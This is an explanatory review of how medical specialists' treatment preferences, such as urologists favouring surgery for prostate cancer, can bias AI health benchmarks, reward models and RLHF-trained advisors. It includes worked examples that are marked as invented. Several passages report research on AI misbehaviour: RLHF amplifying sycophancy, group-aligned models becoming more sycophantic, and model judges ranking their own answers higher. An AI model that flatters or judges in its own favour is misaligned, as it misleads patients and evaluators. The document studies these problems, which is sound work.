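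But the criteria may have given the specialists little to disagree about. The dataset covers matters such as whether a reply refers an emergency, asks for missing information or expresses suitable doubt. A urologist and a radiation oncologist could easily agree that a reply should admit uncertainty and still disagree about which treatment it should recommend.

Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) built a successor, HealthBench Professional, around doctors' own conversations with ChatGPT. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, the test has 525 tasks from 28 specialties, chosen from 15,079 candidates, and 190 doctors in 50 countries contributed. The doctor who held a conversation also wrote the criteria for scoring it. Other doctors then reviewed the task and settled any ambiguities.

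OpenAI did match specialists to tasks, but to write answers for comparison with the models' answers. These doctors had unlimited time and could search the web, but could not use AI. They scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The specialists' lower score may partly reflect disagreement about what a good answer should contain, since other doctors had written the criteria.

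OpenMFM does not mention matching the doctors who wrote and reviewed the criteria by specialty, but some matching probably happened anyway. A urologist who uses ChatGPT at work will mostly ask about urology, and would then write the criteria for the answer. If that urologist thought surgery was best for a man who would do equally well with radiation, a reply recommending radiation could lose points. A reviewer from another specialty might object to that criterion, but another urologist might not see a problem with it.

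In 2026, one group of researchers did match raters to questions by specialty. They used 620 questions that doctors in 30 specialties had sent to a specialised clinical AI tool, plus 187 from HealthBench. For each question, doctors from the relevant specialty compared answers from that tool and three general models. The 149 raters preferred the specialised tool by 25 to 39 percentage points on qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. The researchers checked whether the length of the answers or a rater's own use of the tool could explain the result. They do not report in their summary whether raters in different specialties preferred different treatments.

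*AI Consilium* (2026) comes closer to a design that could detect specialty bias. In this test, models play several specialists chosen to suit the case. Each simulated specialist gives an opinion before they reach a joint conclusion, and doctors score each opinion as well as the conclusion. If surgeons and radiation oncologists both scored every opinion, researchers could see whether each group scored its own specialty's opinions higher.

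All of these are tests, so their raters' preferences don't automatically end up in a model. They could if a developer trained a model on similar criteria or used the scores to decide which version to release.

### Should a urologist rate urology answers?

Specialists are probably better than other doctors at spotting mistakes in their own field, which is a good reason to give them cases from that field. But the panel studies suggest that they will also favour their own procedures.

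Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies about localized prostate cancer. In 60 pairs, one reply contains a medical error. In the other 40, both replies are accurate and equally clear, but one recommends surgery and the other radiation for a man who would do equally well with either and has stated no preference. The figures below are invented.

| Raters | Errors spotted, out of 60 | Surgery preferred, out of 40 |
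|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 42 | 20 |
| Urologists | 54 | 32 |
| Radiation oncologists | 54 | 16 |
| Half urologists, half radiation oncologists | 54 | 24 |

Urologists spot 12 more errors than general practitioners do, but they also prefer surgery in 12 more pairs than an even split would give. A developer who judged raters only by the errors they caught would choose specialists over general practitioners, but wouldn't notice that the two groups of specialists prefer different treatments. Combining the two groups keeps their knowledge and removes most of the bias. Some bias remains because the urologists in this example favour their own treatment more strongly than the other specialists do, as in the recorded consultations.

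The developer would also have to decide which specialty a case belongs to. If software labels a question about prostate cancer "urology" and sends it only to urologists, they form a single-specialty panel. Fitch and colleagues report that most users of the RAND/UCLA method recommend against such panels because several specialties usually have a part in treatment decisions. The label could therefore determine which treatment the ratings favor, even if the software's designer had no opinion about prostate cancer.

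Adding more specialties does not always help. Fitch and colleagues describe a Dutch panel on benign prostate enlargement that included only urologists, because general practitioners in the Netherlands did not choose between the more and less invasive treatments. A Spanish panel on heart procedures left out general internists for a similar reason. It had four heart surgeons, four cardiologists who performed invasive procedures and four who did not, so neither the surgeons nor the invasive cardiologists had a majority.

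Specialty can also affect how raters respond to one another. In panels on mental health treatment, general practitioners and mental health professionals differed in their first ratings and in how much they changed those ratings between rounds. If members of one specialty yield more easily, a panel split evenly between the two could still end up closer to the other's view. Raters who score AI answers alone avoid that influence but miss discussion that might expose a misunderstanding.

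*EvidenceAgentBench* instead bases its criteria on systematic reviews, which assess all the research on a question, so the criteria don't depend on one doctor's opinion. A review that found no difference between surgery and radiation could justify taking points from any reply that recommended one of them to every patient. But review writers can have preferences too, as guideline writers seem to. The test's author drafted the criteria, and doctors have yet to check them.

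No choice of doctors fully solves the problem when the best treatment depends on the patient's preferences. Panellists in the RAND/UCLA method rate a procedure for an average patient, and Fitch and colleagues involve patients only after doctors have judged whether it works. A panel could correctly rate both surgery and radiation as appropriate for a man with prostate cancer without settling which he should choose.

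### Moving a model towards one doctor's decisions

Isaac Kohane, a medical informatics researcher at Harvard, has studied what happens when the choice of doctor determines what counts as a good answer. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) tested three models, all now old, on triage, which means deciding which patient to see first. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of invented patients, and each model chose between the patients in 200 pairs. The paper compared the models' choices with those of a single clinician, Kohane.

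The models agreed with these decisions only slightly more often than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.17 and Gemini Advanced 0.23. On pairs marked as hard decisions, they scored between 0.01 and 0.11. Another clinician might also have disagreed with Kohane on the hard cases, so low agreement there does not mean that the models were wrong.

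Kohane then showed the models 100 of the clinician's decisions about other pairs and asked them to decide again. The Alignment Compliance Index measures how much the examples changed their answers:

index = (*C* after − *C* before) + *λ* × (*P* after − *P* before)

*C* is the model's agreement with the clinician, and *P* is its agreement with itself when it repeats the task. The weight *λ* sets how much consistency counts, and Kohane set it to 1. If agreement with the clinician rose from 0.20 to 0.35 and consistency rose from 0.60 to 0.70, the index would be 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

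The index can be positive even when a model agrees less with the clinician than before. If agreement fell from 0.20 to 0.10 while consistency rose from 0.60 to 0.90, the index would be −0.10 + 0.30 = 0.20. Researchers would need to look at the change in *C* separately to learn whose views a model has adopted.

The index also doesn't depend on whether the clinician is right, so researchers could use it to study specialty bias by calculating it once with urologists' decisions as the target and once with radiation oncologists'. A model that moved much further towards the urologists' decisions would be easier to influence in that direction. But researchers would have to allow for the model's starting point, since a model that already agreed with urologists would have little room to move closer.

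Kohane tried changing the target with a new rule that every patient with eye pain should be seen first. An eye specialist might want something similar, although Kohane did not present it as a specialist's preference. Small changes to the target greatly changed how the models ranked against each other, so the model that agrees best with some doctors may not agree best with others.

One clinician's decisions can't show how much doctors differ. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposed an international effort to collect far more decisions. A major part of it, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record the decisions people make, and those they think they should make, in many clinical situations. To reveal specialty bias, the study would need to record each doctor's specialty and have doctors from different specialties judge the same cases. The cases would also need to include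 choices between treatments, because deciding which patient to see first doesn't show whether a doctor favours surgery or radiation.

The study will include lay people as well as professionals. The lay people's answers could reveal preferences that urologists and radiation oncologists share but their patients do not.

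## What does a reward model learn when specialties disagree?

A reward model that treats all raters alike learns something close to their average preference. Later training can then turn a slight average preference for surgery into almost always recommending it. No published study seems to have tested this on ratings labelled by specialty, so the support for it comes from arithmetic, theory and experiments with other kinds of disagreement.

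### From choices to scores

Raters usually compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores:

log-odds of preferring A to B = score of A − score of B

The odds are the chance that a rater prefers A divided by the chance that they prefer B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If A and B have equal scores, raters should split evenly. If A scores 0.2 higher, 55% should prefer A, and if it scores 2 higher, 88% should.

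Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal result of this training. For two answers, it comes to:

odds of A over B after training = odds before × exp(score gap / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model move further. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising text. Their method skips the separate reward model but is designed to reach the same result, so the same arithmetic applies.

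### A slight preference becomes a strong one

Suppose surgeons and radiation oncologists compare two answers about a man with localized prostate cancer. One answer recommends surgery and the other recommends radiation. Both are accurate, and either treatment would suit him. In this invented example, surgeons prefer the surgery answer 80% of the time and radiation oncologists prefer it 30% of the time. The table shows the ideal result at β = 0.1 for a language model that initially recommended the two treatments equally often.

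| Surgeons' share of the ratings | Ratings that favour surgery | Score gap | Advisor recommends surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 46.7% | −0.13 | 21% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Half | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| Two thirds | 63.3% | 0.55 | 99.6% |

If the specialties are equally represented, 55% of the ratings favour surgery, which gives a score gap of 0.20. Dividing this by β (0.1) gives 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4, so the odds of a surgery recommendation rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, a probability of about 88%.

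Equal numbers of surgeons and radiation oncologists would tilt the result toward surgery here, because the surgeons are further from an even split (30 points) than the radiation oncologists (20 points). A neutral result needs 40% surgeons. To work that out, the developer would have to measure each specialty's preference, which requires knowing who gave each rating.

A stronger penalty reduces the exaggeration. With equal numbers, the advisor would recommend surgery 60% of the time at β = 0.5 and 55% at β = 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the model started at even odds. The paper calls the extreme case, in which the minority's view almost disappears, "preference collapse".

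Training multiplies the model's existing odds of recommending surgery, so the result depends on where the model started. If pretraining left the model recommending surgery 70% of the time, the equal panel would raise that to 95%. A model that started by recommending radiation 99% of the time would still recommend surgery only 7% of the time after the same training. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually repeat the same recommendation, so some may start too far to one side for a mild rater preference to change much.

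Some developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair of answers. If three raters drawn at random from the equal panel judge each pair, the majority will favour surgery 57.5% of the time instead of 55%. The advisor would then recommend surgery 95% of the time instead of 88%.

Reward models can also change advice without further training. In "best-of-N" selection, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose the language model writes four answers, each equally likely to recommend surgery or radiation, and surgery answers always score slightly higher. The patient then gets a surgery recommendation unless all four answers recommend radiation, so surgery is recommended 94% of the time, however small the score gap.

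The best evidence that this mechanism operates in practice comes from research on sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how raters' preference for agreement can lead a reward model to score agreeable answers higher, a gap that optimisation then widens. They found that such gaps were common and that the models' behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried. A preference for surgery could develop in the same way, but they did not test this.

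### Adding a balanced answer

A chatbot can also describe both treatments and ask the man what matters most to him. Suppose the raters compare this balanced answer with the other two and all rank it second. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that every surgeon now ranks the surgery answer first and every radiation oncologist ranks the radiation answer first.

If half the raters are surgeons and half are radiation oncologists, every answer wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. If two-thirds are surgeons, the surgery answer wins 67% of its comparisons, the balanced answer 50% and the radiation answer 33%. At β = 0.1, an advisor that initially gave all three answers equally often would, after training, recommend surgery 99% of the time and give the balanced answer about 1%. All the raters find the balanced answer acceptable, but this does little to raise its score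 because each of them prefers another answer.

The result changes if 20% of the raters in each specialty rank the balanced answer first and their own treatment second, even with the same two-thirds majority. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against surgery | Against balanced | Against radiation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | – | 53% | 67% | 60% |
| Balanced | 47% | – | 73% | 60% |
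| Radiation | 33% | 27% | – | 30% |

The balanced answer now ties with surgery because it does better against radiation than surgery does, even though most raters would choose surgery over it in a direct comparison. With slightly more than 20%, it would come first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general feature of Bradley–Terry scoring, which favours compromise answers over those that divide raters.

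They also point out that language models often write the same answer in several forms, and these near-copies can change the scores. If raters also compared a second, reworded surgery answer, surgery would average 57% and the balanced answer 56%. If the extra answer recommended radiation instead, the balanced answer would lead by 64% to 62%. So the winner can depend on which recommendation the model wrote twice. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone then has to decide what counts as close.

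### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the ratings but is not part of the reward model's input. A rater's specialty is hidden context if the developer pools the ratings without recording who gave them.

They prove that, under hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives, as in the last column of the table. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate matches the real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers end up in order of their real win rates. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a separate score for every answer.

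A win rate does not measure how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The students who need the grant lose much more than the majority gains. In medicine, surgery could win most comparisons because many raters slightly prefer it, even if the few who object have a serious reason.

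Pooled choices can also make disagreement look like neutrality. If half the ratings favour surgery, the raters may all regard the treatments as equal, or they may be split into two groups with opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues note that a single comparison from each rater cannot distinguish these cases. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that choices between pairs cannot reveal hidden types of rater, whereas rankings of three or more answers can. Asking raters for their specialty would be simpler than inferring these groups from their choices.

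Raters may also have a reason to misstate their views. A surgeon who thinks the balanced answer is second best could help the answer favoring surgery by ranking the balanced one last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward this kind of tactic.

One proposed remedy for undetected disagreement is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Researchers tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% when it learned from the harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% when it learned from both. A similar drop after pooling two specialties' ratings would be a sign to a developer that the specialties disagreed. A wide range of scores for one answer would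 not be enough to show that specialty was the cause.

A reward model also has to score answers to questions that no rater has seen, so it can't treat each answer separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, a simple reward model can rank one answer above another that every rater preferred. For example, a model that had learned from hundreds of comparisons to reward surgery might favour it for a frail man whom every surgeon would send for radiation. The proof shows only that such failures are possible, so we don't know how common they are.

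### Keeping the specialties apart

If the developer knows each rater's specialty, the most direct solution is to train a separate reward model for each specialty. In the example with two answers, the surgeons' model would score surgery 1.39 higher than radiation, and the radiation oncologists' model would score radiation 0.85 higher than surgery. An advisor trained on either model alone at β = 0.1 would recommend that specialty's treatment more than 99.9% of the time.

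If the developer averaged the two sets of scores, the advice would still favour surgery. The average gap is 0.27 in surgery's favour, and the advisor would recommend surgery 94% of the time, compared with 88% when the ratings were pooled. Averaging gives the surgeons' preference more weight because it is stronger. Using separate models makes the disagreement visible, but the developer still has to decide how to settle it.

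Other methods allow for raters who don't fit neatly into groups. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models and weights them according to the context. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few shared scoring functions and represents each rater as a mixture of them. A urologist who often recommends radiation could then have a different mixture from one who rarely does. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of decisions about humanitarian aid, also learns several sets of priorities and chooses among them using recorded facts about the situation. It was designed this way because a single reward model fitted to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds.

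In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models without using group labels. They aim for the share of models that score one answer higher to match the share of raters who prefer it. In the equal panel, reward models with 55% of the total weight would score surgery higher. In their tests, these sets matched the raters' divisions more closely than the best possible single reward model could.

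They suggest three ways to use such a set of reward models. The chatbot could show a patient the answers that all the models favour, or use the model that fits his stated preferences. It could also pick a model at random according to its weight, which would preserve the raters' split across many patients. But a man choosing between surgery and radiation has little reason to want a 55% chance of being told to have surgery. Xiao and colleagues' method has the same drawback, because it changes the training penalty to make the advisor match the raters' split. It reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% in two small models that are now old.

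Comparing answers directly instead of scoring them doesn't solve the problem either. In "Nash learning", developers look for a mixture of answers that wins at least half of the raters' comparisons against any other mixture. If a majority of raters prefer one answer to each of the others, the best mixture contains only that answer. With the equal panel's 55% majority for surgery and no penalty for departing from the starting model, the advisor would always recommend surgery.

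Recent tests have used demographic groups, not specialties. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compared ways of making a model answer as a given group would. It measured how much more often a model gave a group's most common answer when set up for that group than when set up for another. For political groups, the difference was 27 percentage points after training on pairs of answers, 15 points after training on example answers, and 6 points when only the prompt named the group. For marital status, the differences were 7, 6 and 0 points. Training can make a model's answers differ by group, but how much depends on the group, and a prompt alone has little effect. As the paper's title indicates, aligning a model with a group can also make it more sycophantic. A model trained to answer like urologists might confirm a urologist's preference more readily.

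*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) trained separate models on different groups' ratings and compared several ways of resolving disagreements between raters. It measured toxicity and emotional awareness. Repeating the experiment with urologists and radiation oncologists as the raters would directly test the predictions above if it measured which treatment each model recommended.

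### Real ratings are more complicated

The examples assume that raters simply pick an answer, but many medical raters work from a rubric such as HealthBench's. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes each HealthBench criterion as worth between −10 and +10 points. If a criterion gives points for asking what the patient values, even a grader who favors surgery has to award them to an answer that asks.

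A rubric can still reflect its author's preferences, and every grader then has to apply them. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for lacking a transparent rationale for the choice and weighting of its criteria. In the part of HealthBench that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, and the rest came from a shared list of 34, which is easier to check for bias because it is so short.

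Many raters may also prefer balanced answers. Most radiation oncologists in the 1998 survey, for example, considered surgery and external radiation equivalent. If such doctors rank the balanced answer first, the earlier example suggests that even a minority of them could change the result. That might not happen if the developer never shows them a balanced answer.

Doctors don't necessarily prefer answers written from a specialist's point of view. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), two clinicians compared answers to about 100 conversations from Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. Excluding ties, they preferred the answer given with no role 41 times and the one given in the matching specialist role 23 times. The study was designed for another purpose, and some of the questions led the model to invent references, so the result is weak evidence of which treatments the clinicians favoured.

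The training formula also describes an ideal end point, and developers may stop training before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The 88% and 99.6% in the example therefore illustrate the direction of the distortion and aren't forecasts for any real chatbot.

### When the rater is a model

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and a model can learn one panel's preferences from very little data. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score answers as particular doctors would. On one diagnostic task, 93 scored answers from two cases raised its exact agreement with the doctors from 46% to 61%. The researchers suggest replacing generalists' scores with specialists' to see whether a study's conclusions change. They have not tried this,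 but looking for specialty bias this way would require few new scores. A few urologists' preferences could also spread to thousands of ratings, because the model learns from so few examples.

Comparing a model rater with doctors as a group may not reveal which specialty's preferences it shares. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that, on complex reasoning, models agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. A model rater that matched the surgeons' ratings whenever doctors disagreed could still reach that level of agreement.

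*AltRA-Test* (2026) found that four model raters passed a test of agreement with the full pool of human raters on whether chatbot conversations were safe. Only Gemma-3-12B still passed when the researchers required agreement in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.1-Pro, failed with Latinx raters. The same test could use medical specialties as its groups.

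Model raters can also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work, then had each model rank all eight answers with the source of each answer hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference, and naming the model that wrote each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%.

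Buckley and colleagues checked three models for self-preference and found no systematic tendency to favour their own answers. But when Ansari and colleagues tested one of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranked its own answers 0.68 places higher than the other models did. The two studies used different tasks, and ranking eight answers side by side may reveal a preference that scoring them against a rubric does not. If self-preference is real, a model that favours surgery could reinforce that bias by rating its own answers.

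Ansari and colleagues found no clear evidence that models' preference for their own answers depended on medical specialty. This preference ranged from 0.91 places for radiology questions to 1.54 for family medicine. Specialty explained 5.7% of the variation between questions, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.19). The preference depended much more on which model did the rating. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how often a model preferred its own answer for a good medical reason.

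The study did not test whether the models favoured any specialty's treatment. Each model wrote its answers in the role of the relevant specialist, and the researchers did not record which treatments the answers recommended. Their measure also compares each model's ranking with the other models' rankings. If all eight models favoured surgery, they would all rank surgery answers highly, and the measure would not detect the shared preference.

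## What reduces specialty bias in advice?

Joint clinics are the most promising remedy so far, because men with low-risk prostate cancer choose surveillance more often when they see a urologist and a radiation oncologist together. Having surgeons admit their bias seems to make the problem worse. For language models, researchers have proposed labels, simulated teams of specialists and grading against guidelines. No published study seems to have tested whether any of these makes a model less likely to favour one specialty's treatment.

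### Surgeons who admit their bias

Patients may not discount a surgeon's advice when the surgeon admits a bias towards surgery. Sah and colleagues studied recordings of 219 men with prostate cancer who saw surgeons at four Veterans Affairs hospitals. According to the University of Utah, 35 of the men heard their surgeon acknowledge this bias. Of those 35, 25 (71%) chose surgery, compared with 47 (26%) of the other 184.

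The two groups' preferences had not differed significantly before the consultation, and the gap remained after adjusting for demographics, cancer stage and how much the men wanted to share in the decision. But the surgeons who admitted a bias also recommended surgery more forcefully. A surgeon who already thought a man needed an operation might have done both, so we can't tell from the recordings how much of the 45-point gap came from the admission.

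To isolate the effect of admitting a bias, the researchers randomly assigned 447 men without prostate cancer to watch one of two videos. In both, an actor playing a surgeon described surgery and radiation, but he admitted a bias in only one. Of the men who heard the admission, 74% chose surgery, compared with 64% of the others. The men who heard the admission had understood it, since 66% of them thought the surgeon was likely to be biased, compared with 40% of the others. The researchers concluded that the admission made the surgeon seem more trustworthy and more competent.

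The 10-point difference is better evidence of a causal effect than the 45-point gap. The men in the experiment made a hypothetical choice that left out surveillance, so the effect on real patients could be larger or smaller. Still, both the experiment and the recordings suggest that disclosure has the opposite of its intended effect.

Suggesting a second opinion had a similar side effect. Surgeons in the recordings recommended surgery more strongly when they suggested seeing another kind of specialist. A man who follows the suggestion will hear the other specialist's view, but one who doesn't may leave with a stronger push towards surgery than if the surgeon hadn't suggested it.

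Disclosure might work differently if it came from someone other than the doctor. In a 2016 interview, *Patients More Likely to Trust Physicians Who Disclose Bias*, Sah named this as a subject for future research. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’* describes an American study in which patients received a letter about doctors' financial conflicts of interest. Their trust in doctors did not change overall, but about a fifth of those who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more.

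### Labels for AI systems

In 2026, a group of researchers proposed a disclosure label for medical AI called "Values In the Model". They gave the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system set up for a hospital that charges for each service might recommend a scan, while an insurer's system might recommend waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, but the man would not know which priorities had produced it.

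To write the labels, researchers would build a large library of short cases in which values conflict. Doctors from various specialties, patients, insurers and others would help develop the cases, and each group's answers would serve as a reference point. One case is about whether to feed a young woman with anorexia against her will. Among clinicians, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first, and 14 language models were also divided.

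A label might then show that a model usually agrees with most insurers but not with most patients, or that it tends to recommend aggressive treatment. Developers would also state whether they had trained or instructed it to favour anyone's interests. Researchers would have to replace the cases from time to time, because models may learn the published ones in training.

Such a label could miss specialty bias if it grouped all doctors together, because urologists' and radiation oncologists' preferences would partly cancel out. It would need to show how often the model recommends surgery and how often it recommends radiation when either would suit the patient, alongside the same figures for each specialty.

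The video experiment is a good reason to test labels on patients before relying on them, because patients might take a label as a sign of honesty and trust the advice more. But the surgeons who admitted their bias also recommended surgery more forcefully, and a label added by a tester or developer would not make a model do the same. The letter about financial conflicts suggests that an impersonal notice may have little effect either way. A model that states its own leaning before it advises is closer to the surgeon's admission, but when Basu tried this with GPT-5.2, the advice hardly improved.

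Labels may be more useful to a hospital than to a patient, because a hospital can compare several models and choose a less biased one. A patient who reads that a chatbot favours surgery still has to work out how much to discount its advice.

### Joint clinics

NEJM Clinician describes a study of 700 men with low-risk prostate cancer at three Harvard-affiliated hospitals. A third attended joint clinics, where urologists and radiation oncologists assessed them at the same time, and the rest saw one or more doctors separately. After adjustment, men at the joint clinics had about twice the odds of choosing surveillance, and the share who had surgery or radiation was about 30% lower.

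In *Models of care and NCCN guideline adherence in very-low-risk prostate cancer*, Aizer, Paly and colleagues found a larger difference: 64% of men with very-low-risk cancer chose surveillance at a joint clinic, compared with 30% of those who saw doctors individually. The two studies probably include some of the same men, so they may not be independent evidence. *Patient and Context Factors in the Adoption of Active Surveillance* found that the odds of choosing surveillance were 2.65 times as high after an assessment by several specialties, though the data are consistent with 1.4 to 5.1 times.

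None of these studies assigned men to clinics at random. A man already reluctant to have treatment may look for a clinic where he can hear both sides, and his choice of surveillance would then be weak evidence that the clinic influenced him.

The Ontario study, *The effect of selection and referral biases*, found that men who saw both specialists had more treatment than men who saw only a urologist. This doesn't contradict the American results, because the American studies compared seeing specialists together with seeing them separately. The Ontario data allow a similar comparison, since 640 of the men saw both specialists on the same day, and these men had less treatment than men who saw them on different days. Among low-risk men, the odds of treatment were 6.0 times as high after same-day visits as after seeing only a urologist, and 10.6 times as high after visits on different days.

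It is less clear that joint clinics reduce specialty bias in particular. In the recorded consultations, urologists and radiation oncologists recommended surveillance about equally often, so a rise in surveillance doesn't show that either group stopped favouring its own treatment over the other's. Surveillance may rise because each doctor is more careful when a colleague who offers the alternative is listening, or because it is the easiest option for both to accept.

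### Heart teams

Guidelines recommend that a "heart team" discuss complex cases of heart disease. The team usually includes a surgeon, an interventional cardiologist (who performs PCI) and a cardiologist who does neither procedure. In *Comparison of Heart Team vs Interventional Cardiologist Recommendations* (2020), Tsang, Schwalm and colleagues had eight such teams review 234 patients for whom an interventional cardiologist had already chosen a treatment. The members voted without seeing that choice or one another's votes, and a larger group met to settle 31 difficult cases.

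The teams disagreed with the original recommendation for 71 patients (30%). They changed 45% of the recommendations for PCI but about 22% of those for bypass surgery, as we would expect if the original cardiologists had favoured PCI. The teams recommended medication alone to 34 patients, compared with 15 originally. The overall shares of patients recommended PCI and surgery did not change significantly.

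However, much of the disagreement may have come from differences between individual doctors. The team's interventional cardiologist agreed with the original cardiologist about only 152 of the 234 patients (65%), less often than the whole team did. Asking a second cardiologist might therefore have changed as many recommendations as asking a team. The teams also worked from records several years old, so medical opinion could have changed since the original recommendations, and they could not ask the patients what they wanted.

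Discussion can bring specialists closer together without much changing what they recommend overall. In *Variations in clinical decision-making between cardiologists and cardiac surgeons* (Denvir, Pell and colleagues, 2006), 53 heart specialists voted on how to treat six patients, discussed them and voted again. In the first vote, surgeons were more likely than the others to choose surgery. After the discussion, agreement rose from 0.26 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but surgery's share of the votes only fell from 48% to 45%. The increase in agreement does not necessarily mean there was less bias, because only about eight of the 53 were surgeons, and they may have moved towards the majority's view rather than towards the evidence.

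A patient's treatment can also depend on which team reviews the case. *The Utility of the SYNTAX Score II and SYNTAX Score 2020* cites one study in which agreement between heart teams was moderate (0.58) and another in which it was very high (0.82). The doctor who presents the case also has some influence. In *How are treatment decisions for myocardial infarction made*, an interview study of British clinicians and patients, clinicians on poor terms with another specialty mentioned presenting information selectively to sway the decision.

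### Simulated tumour boards

Developers have tried to reproduce these meetings with language models. They usually give several copies of a model different role prompts, let each copy respond to the case and to the others' views, and then combine their answers.

Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System*, built a board of seven roles. Two are doctors, an oncologist and a radiologist, and the other five include a nurse, a nutritionist and someone to speak for the patient. All seven run on the same model, Qwen-2.5-72B, though each also has reference material for its role. Each scores seven options, which include surgery and radiotherapy, although the board has neither a surgeon nor a radiation oncologist. The system then weights each role's scores:

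weight = confidence ÷ (1 + ln(1 + number of concerns))

Each role rates its own confidence from 0 to 1 and lists clinical drawbacks as concerns. If two roles are equally confident, one that lists two concerns gets 48% as much weight as one that lists none. If the board did include a surgeon, that surgeon would have more influence by mentioning no drawbacks than by carefully listing them.

If the roles don't agree closely enough, the system prompts those furthest from the average to reconsider, for up to three rounds. It reached consensus in 89.3% of cases and averaged 87.5% on five sets of medical questions, compared with 83.8% for the best rival system. Those scores are evidence of medical knowledge, but they provide little evidence about whether the board would be neutral between surgery and radiation. Pressing dissenters to reconsider could also hide a disagreement that a patient should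 hear about.

A board can also divide the work by type of information instead of by profession. In *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a board organised this way got an expert score of 4.60, compared with 3.76 for a single model. This may improve the advice, but no member of the board represents a particular specialty.

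The largest comparison with real meetings, *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), draws on 611 cases from 219 tumour board meetings on YouTube. In one test, nine models answered questions that a board had asked a particular specialist. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 3.43 out of 5 for matching the specialist's answer.

In the other test, 14 models each simulated whole meetings from a case summary and the slides. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 2.78 out of 5 for matching the real board's conclusion. A 3 means the overall plan matched but an important part differed, and a 2 means the patient would have had a meaningfully different course of treatment. Another language model gave the scores, and Li and colleagues have not yet compared them with clinicians' scores.

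A low score can still mean good advice, because the real board could be wrong or the case could have several good answers. In a study of 100 lung cancer cases at one hospital, experts rated GPT-5's recommendations above those of the hospital's own board. TrialX's *Benchmarking large language models* describes a design that addresses this problem by having two independent human boards for each cancer site judge the same invented cases as the models. Researchers can then see how much the boards disagree with each other.

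*OpenTumorBoard* does not measure specialty bias, because it scores models on how closely they match real boards' decisions. If real boards lean towards surgery, a simulated board that also does so will score well. Models trained on the benchmark's recorded meetings can also learn such habits. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on them, its score rose from 1.58 to 1.86, which means its decisions moved closer to the boards', whatever the boards' reasons.

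### One model in three roles

In the simulated meetings of *OpenTumorBoard*, a single model generates the entire transcript, including which specialists attend, what each says and what they conclude. The "surgeon" and the "radiation oncologist" are therefore based on the same training data and the same case summary, and any preference the model has can affect both.

Real specialists may know different things. In one of the recorded meetings, the board withdrew a proposal to irradiate a man's prostate area again after the radiation oncologist pointed out how large a dose the man had already received. A simulated radiation oncologist could make the same point only if the dose were in the case material and the model used it.

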